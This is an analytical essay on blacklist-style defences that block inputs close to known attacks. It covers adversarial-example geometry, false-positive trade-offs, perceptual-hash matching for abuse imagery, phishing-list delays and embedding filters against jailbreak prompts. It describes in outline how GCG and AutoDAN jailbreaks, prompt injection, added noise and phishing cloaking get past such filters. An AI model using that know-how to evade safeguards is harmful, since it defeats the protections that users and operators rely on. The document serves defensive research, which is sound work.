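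In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, however, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in the 2017 count. Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the permitted range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly at right angles. Their own method, which keeps the pixels in range throughout the search, found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 per cent of MNIST images, where many pixels are already at one end of the range.

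They found many more perpendicular attack directions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All 100 photographs they tested had at least 50, and they stopped searching there only because of the computation required. A perturbation of length 0.5 in each of the first ten directions was enough to fool an ordinary network. The boundary also stayed close between those directions, which is evidence against the older idea that adversarial samples occur in isolated pockets.

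Paiton and colleagues also tested networks trained on adversarial samples. One of these classified 91 per cent of images correctly with no perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5 reduced this to 65 per cent in the first direction and 87 per cent in the tenth. A blacklist added to such a network would have far fewer directions to cover at that length.

These distances are much smaller than the 2017 blacklist's radius of 0.1√*d*. A CIFAR-10 photograph has *d* = 3,072 pixel values, so the radius would be 5.5, while two attacks of length 0.5 on the same photograph are at most 1 apart. One entry would cover all such attacks on that photograph, along with the original, and the attacker would start from a different photograph. The number of directions around one image limits coverage only when the radius is about as small as the perturbations. With a larger radius, the variety of images matters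 more.

Researchers still disagree about why attackers have so much room. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) suggests that high-dimensional spaces leave most inputs close to some boundary, or that networks behave almost linearly near each input, so many small changes add up. Both explanations can be true. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) presents tests on images of many sizes which support the view that high dimension matters, but it leaves open whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the design of the networks. If the cause is the design, better classifiers could leave attackers less room, which would make blacklists more effective.

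### When one entry covers more variants

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes every feature. If the noise affects only *m* of the *d* features, two variants lie about *s*√(2*m*) apart, while the match radius remains *r*√*d*. With many features, an entry catches most variants if *m*/*d* is less than *r*²/(2*s*²). When *r* and *s* are equal, the noise must affect fewer than half the features. If a spammer varied 10 of 60 features with noise of 0.1, one entry would stop 99.9 per cent of the variants, compared with 0.04 per cent when all 60 vary. With the Reverse Engineering noise of 0.5, the limit falls to 2 per cent of the features, or about one of the 60.

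The same calculation holds for any *m* perpendicular directions. There is some evidence that the smallest effective perturbations of a neural network lie mostly in a few directions. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, split a network's calculation into a fixed part and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with *L* layers, the correction responds to at most *L* − 1 directions. On MNIST, removing those directions from a set of attacks reduced their success rate from 28 to 9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25 per cent.

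Johnson and Rim's result is of limited help to a blacklist because they recompute the directions for every input. Attacks on one image may share a few directions that attacks on another image don't use. The result also applies only to very small perturbations, and an attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can use many more directions.

A defender can instead use a feature extractor that brings variants closer together, as a list of phishing domains does. The derivation uses the distances between stored forms, so variation that the extractor discards no longer affects them.

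For language models, a suitable extractor may need to keep only a few numbers. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text a model has been asked to process. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) locates the model's decision to comply in its hidden state, the 2,560 numbers that represent the text at one stage of processing. Replacing the whole hidden state flipped the decision in 90.5 per cent of cases, and replacing only its components along eight directions flipped it in 81 per cent. An extractor that kept only those eight components might ignore most differences in wording between two injections. The experiment does not test whether different injections lie close together along those directions.

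*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It represents each prompt by a fingerprint of 15 numbers. Jailbreak prompts made by GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, form a cluster separate from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. A detector built on the fingerprint caught 99.9 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. A blacklist using the same fingerprint could probably stop many GCG prompts with a few entries, even if their added strings had nothing in common. Other kinds of jailbreak might fall outside the GCG cluster, and that cluster is right beside the harmless one, so the match radius would have to be smaller than the gap between them.

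## How wide can the match radius be before legitimate inputs are blocked?

Legitimate inputs usually far outnumber attacks, so a match radius that blocks even a small share of them can do more harm than good. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 legitimate inputs a day and 1,000 attacks that its classifier would let through. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the blacklist blocks 10,000 legitimate inputs a day. Even if it also blocks every attack, ten of every eleven blocked inputs are legitimate.

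With *L* legitimate inputs, *A* attacks, a false positive rate *f* and coverage *c*, the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks is

*cA* / (*cA* + *fL*).

The next table applies this to the same service with coverage of 45 per cent, the average for Anchor Points attacks in the 2017 test.

| False positive rate | Legitimate inputs blocked per day | Attacks stopped per day | Share of blocks that are attacks |
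|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 450 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 450 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 450 | 98% |

Half the blocks are correct when *f* = *cA*/*L*, which is 0.045 per cent here. A defender who thinks losing a customer's email is ten times as bad as delivering a spam message needs *f* to be no more than a tenth of that, 0.0045 per cent. Confirming a rate that low would take about 67,000 legitimate inputs without a single match, because when none of *n* inputs matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence).

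How quickly *f* rises with the radius depends on where the legitimate inputs lie. If they fill *k* dimensions evenly around an entry, the number within distance *r* is proportional to *r*ᵏ. Widening *r* from 0.1 to 0.16, which can let one entry catch most noisy variants of an attack, would multiply the false matches by 43 if *k* is 8 and by about 12,000 if *k* is 20. But if no legitimate inputs lie near the entry, the wider radius adds no false matches.

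### A limit on detection

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a distance-based defence can detect at a given false positive rate. The paper is about stateful defences, which store recent queries, but its derivation requires only that the defence flag inputs close to a stored one. The limits therefore also apply to a blacklist, with coverage in place of the detection rate.

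They begin with a toy model in which the feature extractor rounds each of an input's *d* coordinates to the nearest whole number:

*H*(*x*) = ⌊*x* + 0.5⌋.

This divides the space into boxes with sides of length 1, and two inputs match if they fall in the same box. Each legitimate input comes from near the centre of a box of its own. If it strays into a neighbouring box, the model counts a false positive, which happens with probability α. The attacker takes a legitimate input and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to every coordinate. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the theorem is

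detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ (1 − α).

To prove it, Hooda and colleagues consider one case in which the defence always misses. If the original input is in its own box and the noisy version is outside it, the two don't match. The original is in its own box with probability 1 − α. The noisy version is least likely to leave the box if the original is exactly at the centre, where the noise has to move a coordinate by more than 0.5. The noise moves any single coordinate that far with probability 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β).

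The last step of the proof contains a slip. Raising that probability to the power *d* gives the chance that every coordinate leaves the box, but the defence misses the attack if even one does. The chance that they all stay is

*q* = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ,

and the corrected limit is

detection rate ≤ *q* + α(1 − *q*).

The printed theorem is still true, because its limit is higher than the corrected one. With thousands of coordinates, though, the printed limit is so close to 100 per cent that it rules out almost nothing. The table gives the corrected limit, which is much more informative, for 60 coordinates and for 3,072, the number of values in a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels.

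| Noise β, in box widths | 60 coordinates, no false positives | 3,072 coordinates, no false positives | 3,072 coordinates, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 47% | near 0% | 1% |

With 3,072 coordinates, increasing the noise from a tenth to a fifth of a box width cuts detection from near-perfect to almost zero. In the bottom row, accepting 1 per cent false positives raises the limit only to 1 per cent, so the defence would stop attacks no more often than it blocks legitimate inputs. Larger boxes would tolerate more noise, but if their width were doubled, each new box would contain the centres of up to 2ᵈ legitimate boxes.

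### Other feature extractors

The second theorem replaces rounding with any feature extractor that roughly preserves distance. For every pair of inputs, the distance after extraction must be at least *K*_L times and at most *K*_U times the distance before it. The defence flags an input whose extracted form lies within *r* of a stored one. If *M* is the average distance between two legitimate inputs, then

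detection rate ≤ P( χ²(*d*) ≤ [ (*K*_U/*K*_L) × (*M*/β) / (1 − α) ]² ),

where χ²(*d*) is again a sum of *d* squared standard normal numbers. The limit falls when the attacker's noise β grows, and rises when legitimate inputs are farther apart or the extractor stretches some distances much more than others.

The proof works by limiting the match radius *r*. Any two legitimate inputs closer than *r*/*K*_U always match, so a defender who wants few false positives can't make *r* too large. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives a maximum *r* of *K*_U*M*/(1 − α). The defence can detect the noise only if its length is at most *r*/*K*_L, and combining this with the maximum *r* gives the theorem.

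For images, this limit is usually too generous to be useful. The noise has a length of about β√*d*, and the limit drops well below 100 per cent only when this length exceeds (*K*_U/*K*_L)*M*/(1 − α). With a perfectly even extractor, the noise would still have to be longer than the average distance between two legitimate inputs. For the small photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 has a length of 0.55, whereas two images made of random pixels are about 23 apart. Real photographs may be somewhat closer together, but their average distance is still far greater than 0.55.

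The theorem is also barely affected by the false positive rates that matter in practice, since raising α from 0 to 1 per cent raises the factor 1/(1 − α) only from 1 to 1.01. Markov's inequality uses the average distance, but false positives come from the few unusually close pairs. A defender choosing a radius would learn more from the distance between each entry and its nearest legitimate inputs.

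A blacklist differs from the theorem's setting in two ways. In the theorem, α is the chance that two particular legitimate inputs match, but an input checked against a blacklist can match any entry, so the blacklist's false positive rate rises with its length. The entries are also attacks rather than legitimate inputs, and their distance from legitimate inputs depends on how the attacker made them. A lightly altered photograph is very close to the original, which other people may also send. An indiscriminate attack from an empty part of the feature space may have no legitimate neighbours, so the defender could give it a much wider radius.

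### Tests on a million images

Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off with the feature extractors of two stateful defences, Blacklight and PIHA. Blacklight's extractor rounds pixel values into coarse steps and hashes short runs of them, and PIHA's blurs the image and records a coarse pattern of its hues. To estimate false positives, they used a million images each from TinyImages (32-by-32-pixel pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For PIHA on ImageNet, they used only 100,000 images and extrapolated because of the computation required. To measure detection, they added noise of four strengths to 100 images.

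In every setting, detecting more attacks meant more false positives, and stronger noise worsened this trade-off. PIHA detected more attacks than Blacklight on TinyImages, but on ImageNet both did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

Blacklight's rounding explains this. As in the toy model, a run of pixels keeps its hash only if every value in it stays within its rounding step. The steps are 50 wide on a scale of 0 to 255. If the noise is measured as a fraction of that scale and pixel values are spread evenly over each step, noise of 0.01 pushes about 4 per cent of values into another step. That would leave 44 per cent of runs unchanged on TinyImages, where a run has 20 values, and about 13 per cent on ImageNet, where it has 50. Doubling the noise would reduce these figures to 18 and 1.4 per cent.

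Hooda and colleagues also tested the effect of *K*_U/*K*_L. They compared 10,000 ImageNet pictures with noisy copies and recorded how much each extractor stretched or shrank the distance between them. PIHA's ratios varied more widely, which suggests a larger *K*_U/*K*_L, and PIHA also had the higher detection rate. They take this as support for the theorem, but the support is weak because a larger ratio only raises the theorem's limit and doesn't make an extractor perform better. They also measured the ratios only between images and their own noisy copies, not between different images. The best extractor for a blacklist would shrink distances between variants of an attack and stretch distances from attacks to legitimate inputs.

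An attacker who adds more noise to avoid detection may pay for it in another way. Many attacks on image classifiers send noisy copies of an image to estimate the gradient of the classifier's error. At any given false positive rate, the gradients that Hooda and colleagues estimated with stronger noise were worse, and following them increased the error by less. (Their theorem on this point can't be right as printed for very weak noise, where it claims near-certain accuracy for an estimate that in fact shrinks to zero, so the measurements are the better evidence.)

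This difficulty protects a stateful defence more than a blacklist, because an attacker who already knows where the boundary is, like the Reverse Engineering attacker in the 2017 test, can spread out the final campaign without estimating any more gradients.

### False matches among photographs

Online platforms already use approximate matching on a very large scale to find copies of known illegal images, mainly child sexual abuse material. They compare perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change gradually as an image changes, and flag an upload if its hash lies within a set distance of one in a database. A blacklist of adversarial samples uses the same matching rule, with that distance as its match radius.

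In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) estimated how many innocent images such a system would flag. They put 100,000 ImageNet pictures in a database and checked 500,000 others against it, using five perceptual hashes at three thresholds each. They then scaled the results up to the 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017.

| Hash | Narrow threshold | Middle threshold | Wide threshold |
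|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million (70) | 130 million (85) | 1.6 billion (90) |
| pHash | 2 million (6) | 104 million (10) | 3.3 billion (14) |
| dHash | 3 million (4) | 106 million (9) | 796 million (12) |
| pHash, continuous version | 18 million (0.6) | 179 million (1.1) | 660 million (1.6) |
| aHash | 175 million (3) | 496 million (5) | 1.1 billion (7) |

The thresholds are in brackets, and each hash has its own scale. PDQ, which Facebook developed, produces 256-bit hashes and compares them by counting the bits that differ. Raising its threshold from 70 to 90 bits multiplies the false matches by about 1,600. Probably nobody would run the systems with figures in the billions. Jain and colleagues expected the middle and wide thresholds to produce too many false positives in practice, and included them to make the test harder for their attacks. Even at the narrow threshold, PDQ's false positive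 rate was about 0.02 per cent, or 200 images per million.

The distances between unrelated photographs help explain why the increase is so steep. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. With PDQ, the average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation about 8, almost exactly as for the number of heads in 256 coin tosses. If distances followed a normal distribution with those values, about a quarter of innocent images would lie within 90 bits of at least one of 100,000 entries, not far from the 36 per cent that Jain and colleagues estimated.

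At a threshold of 70 bits, however, the same curve predicts fewer than 1,000 false matches a day on WhatsApp, while Jain and colleagues estimate about a million. The other false matches presumably come from pictures that look alike for a reason, such as two photographs of the same scene. Some may be duplicates that their partly automated search of ImageNet missed. So the false matches at a narrow radius are mostly lookalikes, but beyond some point the radius also starts to include unrelated images by chance. A defender can estimate that point by measuring the distances between ordinary inputs, and keep the radius well below it.

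A long hash doesn't necessarily allow a wide match radius. Blockhash also produces 256 bits, but its distances vary so widely that, by the same reasoning, it separates unrelated photographs only about as well as 41 independent bits would. Wavehash gave 5,527 of the Flickr photographs the same hash, so blacklisting one of them would block all the others even with a radius of zero.

Shared content can also bring legitimate inputs within the match radius. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to every photograph, the average distance between unrelated images fell from 49 to 33 per cent of the bits for Blockhash and from 49 to 43 per cent for pHash. PDQ's average fell only from 50 to 48 per cent, but if distances are normally distributed, even that makes a chance match within 90 bits about 100 times as likely. An email filter could have the same problem with newsletters built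 from one template or messages that end in the same legal notice.

### Photographs of faces

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is among the most widely used perceptual hashes for finding abuse images. It describes an image with 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually compare two hashes by the straight-line distance between them. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested it on 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses. No two photographs matched at thresholds up to 200. The share of photographs with a false match was 0.3 per cent at 225, 3.3 per cent at 400 and 19 per cent at 500. He suggests a threshold of 150 to 175, perhaps lower for a service that checks billions of images.

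In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found false matches inside that range. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and counted the pairs that matched although the pictures looked different. They found one such pair at a threshold of 150 and 32 at 175. They found none in a set of photographs without people.

The two studies are compatible. Steinebach's 2,000 photographs form only about 2 million pairs, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's form about 20 billion. At the false-match rate for faces with a threshold of 175, the expected number of false matches in his test is about 0.003, so finding none is no evidence that the threshold is safe.

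Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extrapolate to a pool of 100 million faces, in which 0.51 per cent of images would have a false match at a threshold of 150 and 16.1 per cent at 175. Under their model, these are also the false positive rates for checking a new face against a database of that size. With 100,000 entries, the rates would be about 0.0005 and 0.016 per cent, or 5 and 160 in every million innocent photographs. The lower figure is based on a single pair and could easily be several times too high or too low.

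The unit also matters for the claim, repeated in a 2023 European Commission report, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped to create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he arrived at it. If the rate is per comparison between two images, one false match in 20 billion pairs doesn't contradict it. If it is per image checked against a whole database, which is how they read it and what matters to a user, their results contradict it by several orders of magnitude.

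Faces resemble one another more than photographs in general do, so their hashes cover less of the available range. The same study tested NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, which produces 96 bits. For photographs without people, each bit was 1 in roughly half the images. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 in either less than 35 per cent or more than 65 per cent of the images. The faces produced 12 false matches with identical hashes, and heavily blurring the photographs raised this to 270. A radius that is safe for one kind of legitimate input may therefore be too wide for another, and an average error rate over all traffic can hide the fact that most errors fall on one group of users.

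Critics of scanning have long predicted many false accusations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replies that platforms introduced PhotoDNA years ago and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That is compatible with the low rates for narrow thresholds, especially if human reviewers discard many of the mistakes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals in 2024, which they consider consistent with their estimates. However, the rates may not be comparable, because the mention of appeals suggests that Meta's figure is a share of the images it acted on, not of all the innocent images it scanned.

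### Getting more room

A better feature extractor can allow a wider match radius without blocking too many legitimate inputs. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a 2026 benchmark for tracing altered images back to registered originals, compares perceptual hashes with descriptors computed by a neural network. The scores of true copies and unrelated images meet near the threshold with the hashes, but are clearly separated with the descriptors. The descriptors are slightly more likely to confuse different photographs of the same product, but the worst of them did so in only 0.7 per cent of cases, at a threshold that let through 1 per cent of false matches overall.

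Another approach is to act only after several matches. Apple designed, and later withdrew, a scanning system for its iCloud photo service that would have revealed nothing about an account's matches until their number passed a threshold, which Apple's engineers have put at about 30 images. If each innocent photograph had a 0.016 per cent chance of matching, an account with 10,000 of them would average 1.6 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be negligible.

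That calculation assumes false matches are independent, but they often aren't. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA gives similar hashes to photographs taken moments apart, so a person who takes 40 pictures of one scene could get dozens of false matches from a single coincidence. Counting only one match per scene would reduce this risk. The approach also works better for finding people who keep collections of illegal images than for filtering spam, because a spammer can send each message from a new account and never reach the threshold.

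## What does a longer list gain, and how long do entries stay useful?

Each blacklist entry blocks some nearby attacks but also blocks nearby legitimate inputs. At a fixed match radius, a longer list therefore has higher coverage and a higher false positive rate. A defender who can tolerate only so many false positives has to narrow the radius around every entry as the list grows.

### The price of each new entry

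Suppose a legitimate input has the same small probability *p* of falling within the match radius of each entry, and the matches are independent. It avoids all *N* entries with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the false positive rate of the whole list is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

which is about *Np* while *Np* is small. Solving for *p* gives the most that each entry can have:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)¹ᐟᴺ.

For a list of 13,811 entries and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, *p* is about 7 in 10 million. If legitimate inputs fill *k* dimensions evenly around an entry, *p* is proportional to *r*ᵏ, so the radius must be roughly proportional to *N*⁻¹ᐟᵏ. The last two columns of the table give the radius as a share of the radius allowed for a list with one entry.

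| Entries | Allowed *p* per entry | Radius, *k* = 8 | Radius, *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 56% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 42% | 71% |
| 13,811 | 7 in 10 million | 30% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 18% | 50% |

The radius shrinks less when there are more dimensions, but coverage may fall much faster as the radius shrinks. For example, coverage falls much faster when an attacker adds noise to 60 features instead of 8.

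In Jain and colleagues' estimates for the perceptual hash PDQ, lowering the threshold from 85 bits to 70 cut false matches by a factor of about 130 with a database of 100,000 entries. By the formula, a database of 13 million images would need the 70-bit threshold to match the false positive rate that the 100,000-entry database had at 85 bits.

The independence assumption is usually wrong, which helps the defender. Two near-identical entries match nearly the same legitimate inputs, so the second adds few false positives. However the entries are arranged, *f* can't exceed *Np*, which it reaches only when no legitimate input matches more than one entry. Keeping *p* to 7 in 10 million is therefore safe, but the radius may be narrower than necessary.

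Whether the longer list is worth the narrower radius depends on how attacks vary. Suppose new attacks fill *j* dimensions around the entries, so that the number within reach of each entry is proportional to *r*ʲ. While the matches of different entries rarely overlap, the whole list catches a number proportional to *N* × *r*ʲ. If the radius shrinks as *N*⁻¹ᐟᵏ to hold false positives steady, this becomes

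coverage ∝ *N*^(1 − *j*/*k*).

If attacks vary in half as many dimensions as legitimate inputs do, a list four times as long has twice the coverage. If they vary in the same number of dimensions, the extra entries add no coverage. If an attacker varies more features than legitimate users do, the longer list covers less than the short one.

### A list of 13,811 jailbreak prompts

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a list of this length in front of language models. They took 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public collection and removed duplicates, malformed text and very short prompts. They kept a prompt only if at least one of two safety classifiers also flagged it as unsafe, which left 13,811.

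The embedding model BGE-M3 turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers, scaled so that every embedding has length 1. The filter blocks a new prompt if its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) to any entry is at least a threshold τ. This means each entry blocks prompts within a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2τ), its match radius. A threshold of 0.66 gives a radius of 0.82, and a stricter threshold of 0.79 gives a radius of 0.65.

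They tested the list on four collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the English results, first at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent on each collection, then at what appears to be a single threshold of 0.66 for all four.

| Test collection | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.66 | False positives at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
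| The collection that supplied the list | 25.6% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| Standard attack templates | 91.9% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 80% | 55% |
| Aegis, the most varied | 3.3% | 28.8% | 11.8% |

The first column makes the filter look better than it would in use, because it uses a different threshold for each collection, about 0.68 for the templates and 0.81 for Aegis. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which kind of attack is coming. Alanova and colleagues propose 0.66 for this purpose and say it gives roughly a 1 per cent false positive rate. The last two columns come from their tests of list length, which don't state a threshold, but the figures are consistent with 0.66 in their threshold tables. If the tests did use 0.66, the false positive rate is close to 1 per cent only for the templates.

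Detection on Aegis hardly changed with two other embedding models, at 3.8 and 3.9 per cent. The low detection may be partly due to a mismatch between the list and the test. Aegis is a content-safety collection that includes harmful requests and sensitive topics as well as reworded attacks, and there is no reason to expect a plainly worded harmful question to be close to the jailbreak prompts on the list. The 3.3 per cent is therefore better evidence of how such a list performs as a general safety filter than of how well it covers new jailbreaks.

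### A longer list or a wider radius

Alanova and colleagues also tested random parts of the list. On the collection that supplied the list, using all of it instead of a quarter raised the detection rate for Russian translations made by the model M2M100 from 64.5 to 81.6 per cent. It also raised the false positive rate from 23.2 to 43.9 per cent.

If false matches were independent, a list four times as long would have raised the false-match rate from 23.2 to 65 per cent. The actual rate was lower because many of the new entries matched harmless prompts that the shorter list already blocked. The longer list blocked about as many harmless prompts as a list of independent entries 2.2 times the original length would have. The same overlap limits detection, which would have risen to 98 per cent with independent entries.

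These figures don't separate the effect of a longer list from the effect of blocking more inputs of every kind. A fairer comparison is between a short list with a wide radius and the full list with a narrower one. The tables allow this comparison for the Russian translations.

| Test collection | List | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection that supplied the list | Half, wider radius | 72.0% | 30.5% |
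| The collection that supplied the list | Full, narrower radius | 71.1% | 29.5% |
| Standard attack templates | Half, wider radius | 71.8% | 0.48% |
| Standard attack templates | Full, narrower radius | 70.9% | 0.12% |

On the first collection, doubling the list gained almost nothing over widening the radius. On the templates, the full list caught almost as many attacks with a quarter of the false positives. The exponent 1 − *j*/*k* roughly predicts both results if template attacks vary in fewer ways than ordinary prompts, while attacks in the first collection vary in about as many ways as the harmless prompts around them. That explanation is a guess, because nobody measured *j* or *k*. The comparison for the first collection was also made at false positive rates near 30 per cent, far higher than a service could accept, and list length might matter more at a stricter setting.

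### The 96 per cent cut in successful jailbreaks

Alanova and colleagues report that their filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first collection by an average of 96.2 per cent across three language models. They don't say which threshold produced this figure, but their results narrow it down. For each test they give the number of jailbreaks that still succeeded and the success rate among the prompts that passed the filter. Dividing the number by the rate gives the number of prompts that passed, so five successes at a rate of 62.5 per cent means that eight prompts passed.

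By this calculation, the filter blocked 97 to 99 per cent of the 500 translated attacks in each language, letting through only 4 to 14. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected only 20 to 23 per cent of translated attacks from the same collection, so the 96.2 per cent figure can't come from that strict setting.

Even the 0.66 threshold seems too strict to explain the figure, because the filter caught only 70 to 91 per cent of the translations at that setting. The threshold may have been looser still, but the false positive rate for translated prompts was already between 29 and 55 per cent at 0.66. Or some of the 500 attacks may have been translations of prompts on the list, which would be very easy to match. In either case, the figure is weak evidence of how many new jailbreaks a usable list would stop.

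The results on the templates are more useful. The same division suggests a threshold of about 0.70 for the translations, at which only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts matched. Successful jailbreaks fell by an average of 50 per cent, less than the detection rates would suggest. With Russian translations sent to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the filter blocked about 72 per cent of attacks but reduced successful ones only from 94 to 44, a cut of 53 per cent. The attacks that passed the filter had a success rate of 31 per cent, against 19 per cent for the whole set. The model was more likely to refuse attacks close to well-known ones even without the filter, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar prompts.

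For JailbreakBench, the number of translated prompts that passed closely matches the number for the 0.66 setting. At that setting, the filter cut successful jailbreaks by an average of 43.7 per cent and blocked 32 to 46 per cent of harmless translated prompts.

### The delay before an entry exists

However long the list is, it can't stop an attack that nobody has confirmed yet. If a campaign sends attacks at a steady rate for a time *T*, and the defender takes a time *D* to list the first one, an entry with coverage *c* can stop at most a share

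*c* × (1 − *D*/*T*)

of the campaign, or nothing if *D* is longer than *T*.

The best measurements of *D* and *T* come from phishing blacklists, where each entry is a web address. PhishTank (2009), a site where volunteers vote on suspected phishing pages, reported a median of 25 hours and 34 minutes to verify a submission in January 2009. Volunteers confirmed 8,666 phishing pages that month, but they could not vote on many others that were already offline when submitted.

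In the same year, *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* described tests of eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing pages less than 30 minutes old. Most of the toolbars caught fewer than 20 per cent of the pages at the start. Twelve hours later, between 47 and 83 per cent were on the blacklists, but 63 per cent of the campaigns had lasted less than two hours. Two tools that added heuristics, or general rules for spotting suspicious pages, caught significantly more at the start than those that used only a blacklist.

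Browser blacklists were much faster by the time *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) tested those of Google, Microsoft and Opera. Over nine months, the researchers put up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing pages, with PayPal's permission, and reported them to the blacklists. Simple pages were listed after as little as 55 minutes on average. Common evasion techniques, including a redirect through a link-shortening service, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a page up to 19 per cent less likely to be listed at all. Some pages that used JavaScript to hide their content until a visitor behaved like a human were never listed.

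Oest and colleagues measured those delays from the time of their own reports. The full delay is longer, because a real victim or analyst first has to notice the page. Reports that included evidence such as a screenshot could speed up the listing of evasive pages, which suggests that part of the delay comes from the blacklist's own checking, not from a shortage of reports.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) recorded 4.8 million victim visits to phishing pages over a year and found that the average campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. The table combines these figures to give the largest share of a campaign that a perfect entry could stop.

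| Time to list the attack | Campaign of 2 hours | Campaign of 21 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 54% | 96% |
| 2 hours 58 minutes | 0% | 86% |
| 25 hours 34 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Assuming that victims arrive at a steady rate is a simplification. If most arrive early, the delay lets through more victims than the table shows. Oest and colleagues cite an estimate that a delay of about three hours can produce up to 20 per cent more victims. For a spam filter or a language model, listing a single attack may also stop later campaigns that reuse the same material.

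### How fast attacks change

A jailbreak prompt that works can circulate for months, whereas phishing addresses last hours. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on templates, and the other 900 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For the JailbreakChat set, the researchers drew ten prompts for each day. In half the draws, on average, they favoured templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and in the rest they favoured those gaining votes fastest. They gave each prompt a different harmful request.

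In one study, a classifier was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged for the next nine, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent over the whole period, the fixed classifier detected 95.8 per cent of jailbreaks, while one retrained weekly detected 99.7 per cent. The weekly version labelled its own new training data and did as well as one trained on human labels. On the last month alone, the fixed classifier detected 94.5 per cent, and versions retrained weekly or monthly both detected 99.7 per cent.

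Updating therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the misses, but the jailbreaks had drifted so slowly that a nine-month-old detector still caught about 19 in 20. The self-labelling version also depended on how much human-labelled data it started with. With one week of that data instead of a month, it detected 97.3 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent with weekly updates, and 95.6 per cent with monthly ones.

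These rates are not estimates of a blacklist's coverage, because a classifier can generalise in ways that a list of stored prompts cannot. The way Piet and colleagues built the collection is better evidence of coverage. The 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts use only 76 templates, so at most 2.5 per cent of them are the first to use a template. A defender who stored each template as soon as it appeared, and could recognise it with any request, would stop at least 97.5 per cent of these prompts. Exact matching on whole prompts would stop almost none, because nearly every prompt contains a different request.

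Both numbers result from the sampling and may differ in real traffic. Real users edit templates, which would make a list less effective, but they also repeat whole prompts, which would make exact matching more effective. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The slow drift in prompts that people share on a website is weak evidence of how an attacker would behave when the defender keeps blocking their prompts.

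The drift can also be sudden. Piet and colleagues tested their updated classifier on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from its training data. It detected 14 per cent of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful answer, and 10 per cent of the AutoDAN prompts that did. Weekly updates based on the classifier's own labels would not have fixed this quickly, because the classifier would have labelled most of the new attacks harmless.

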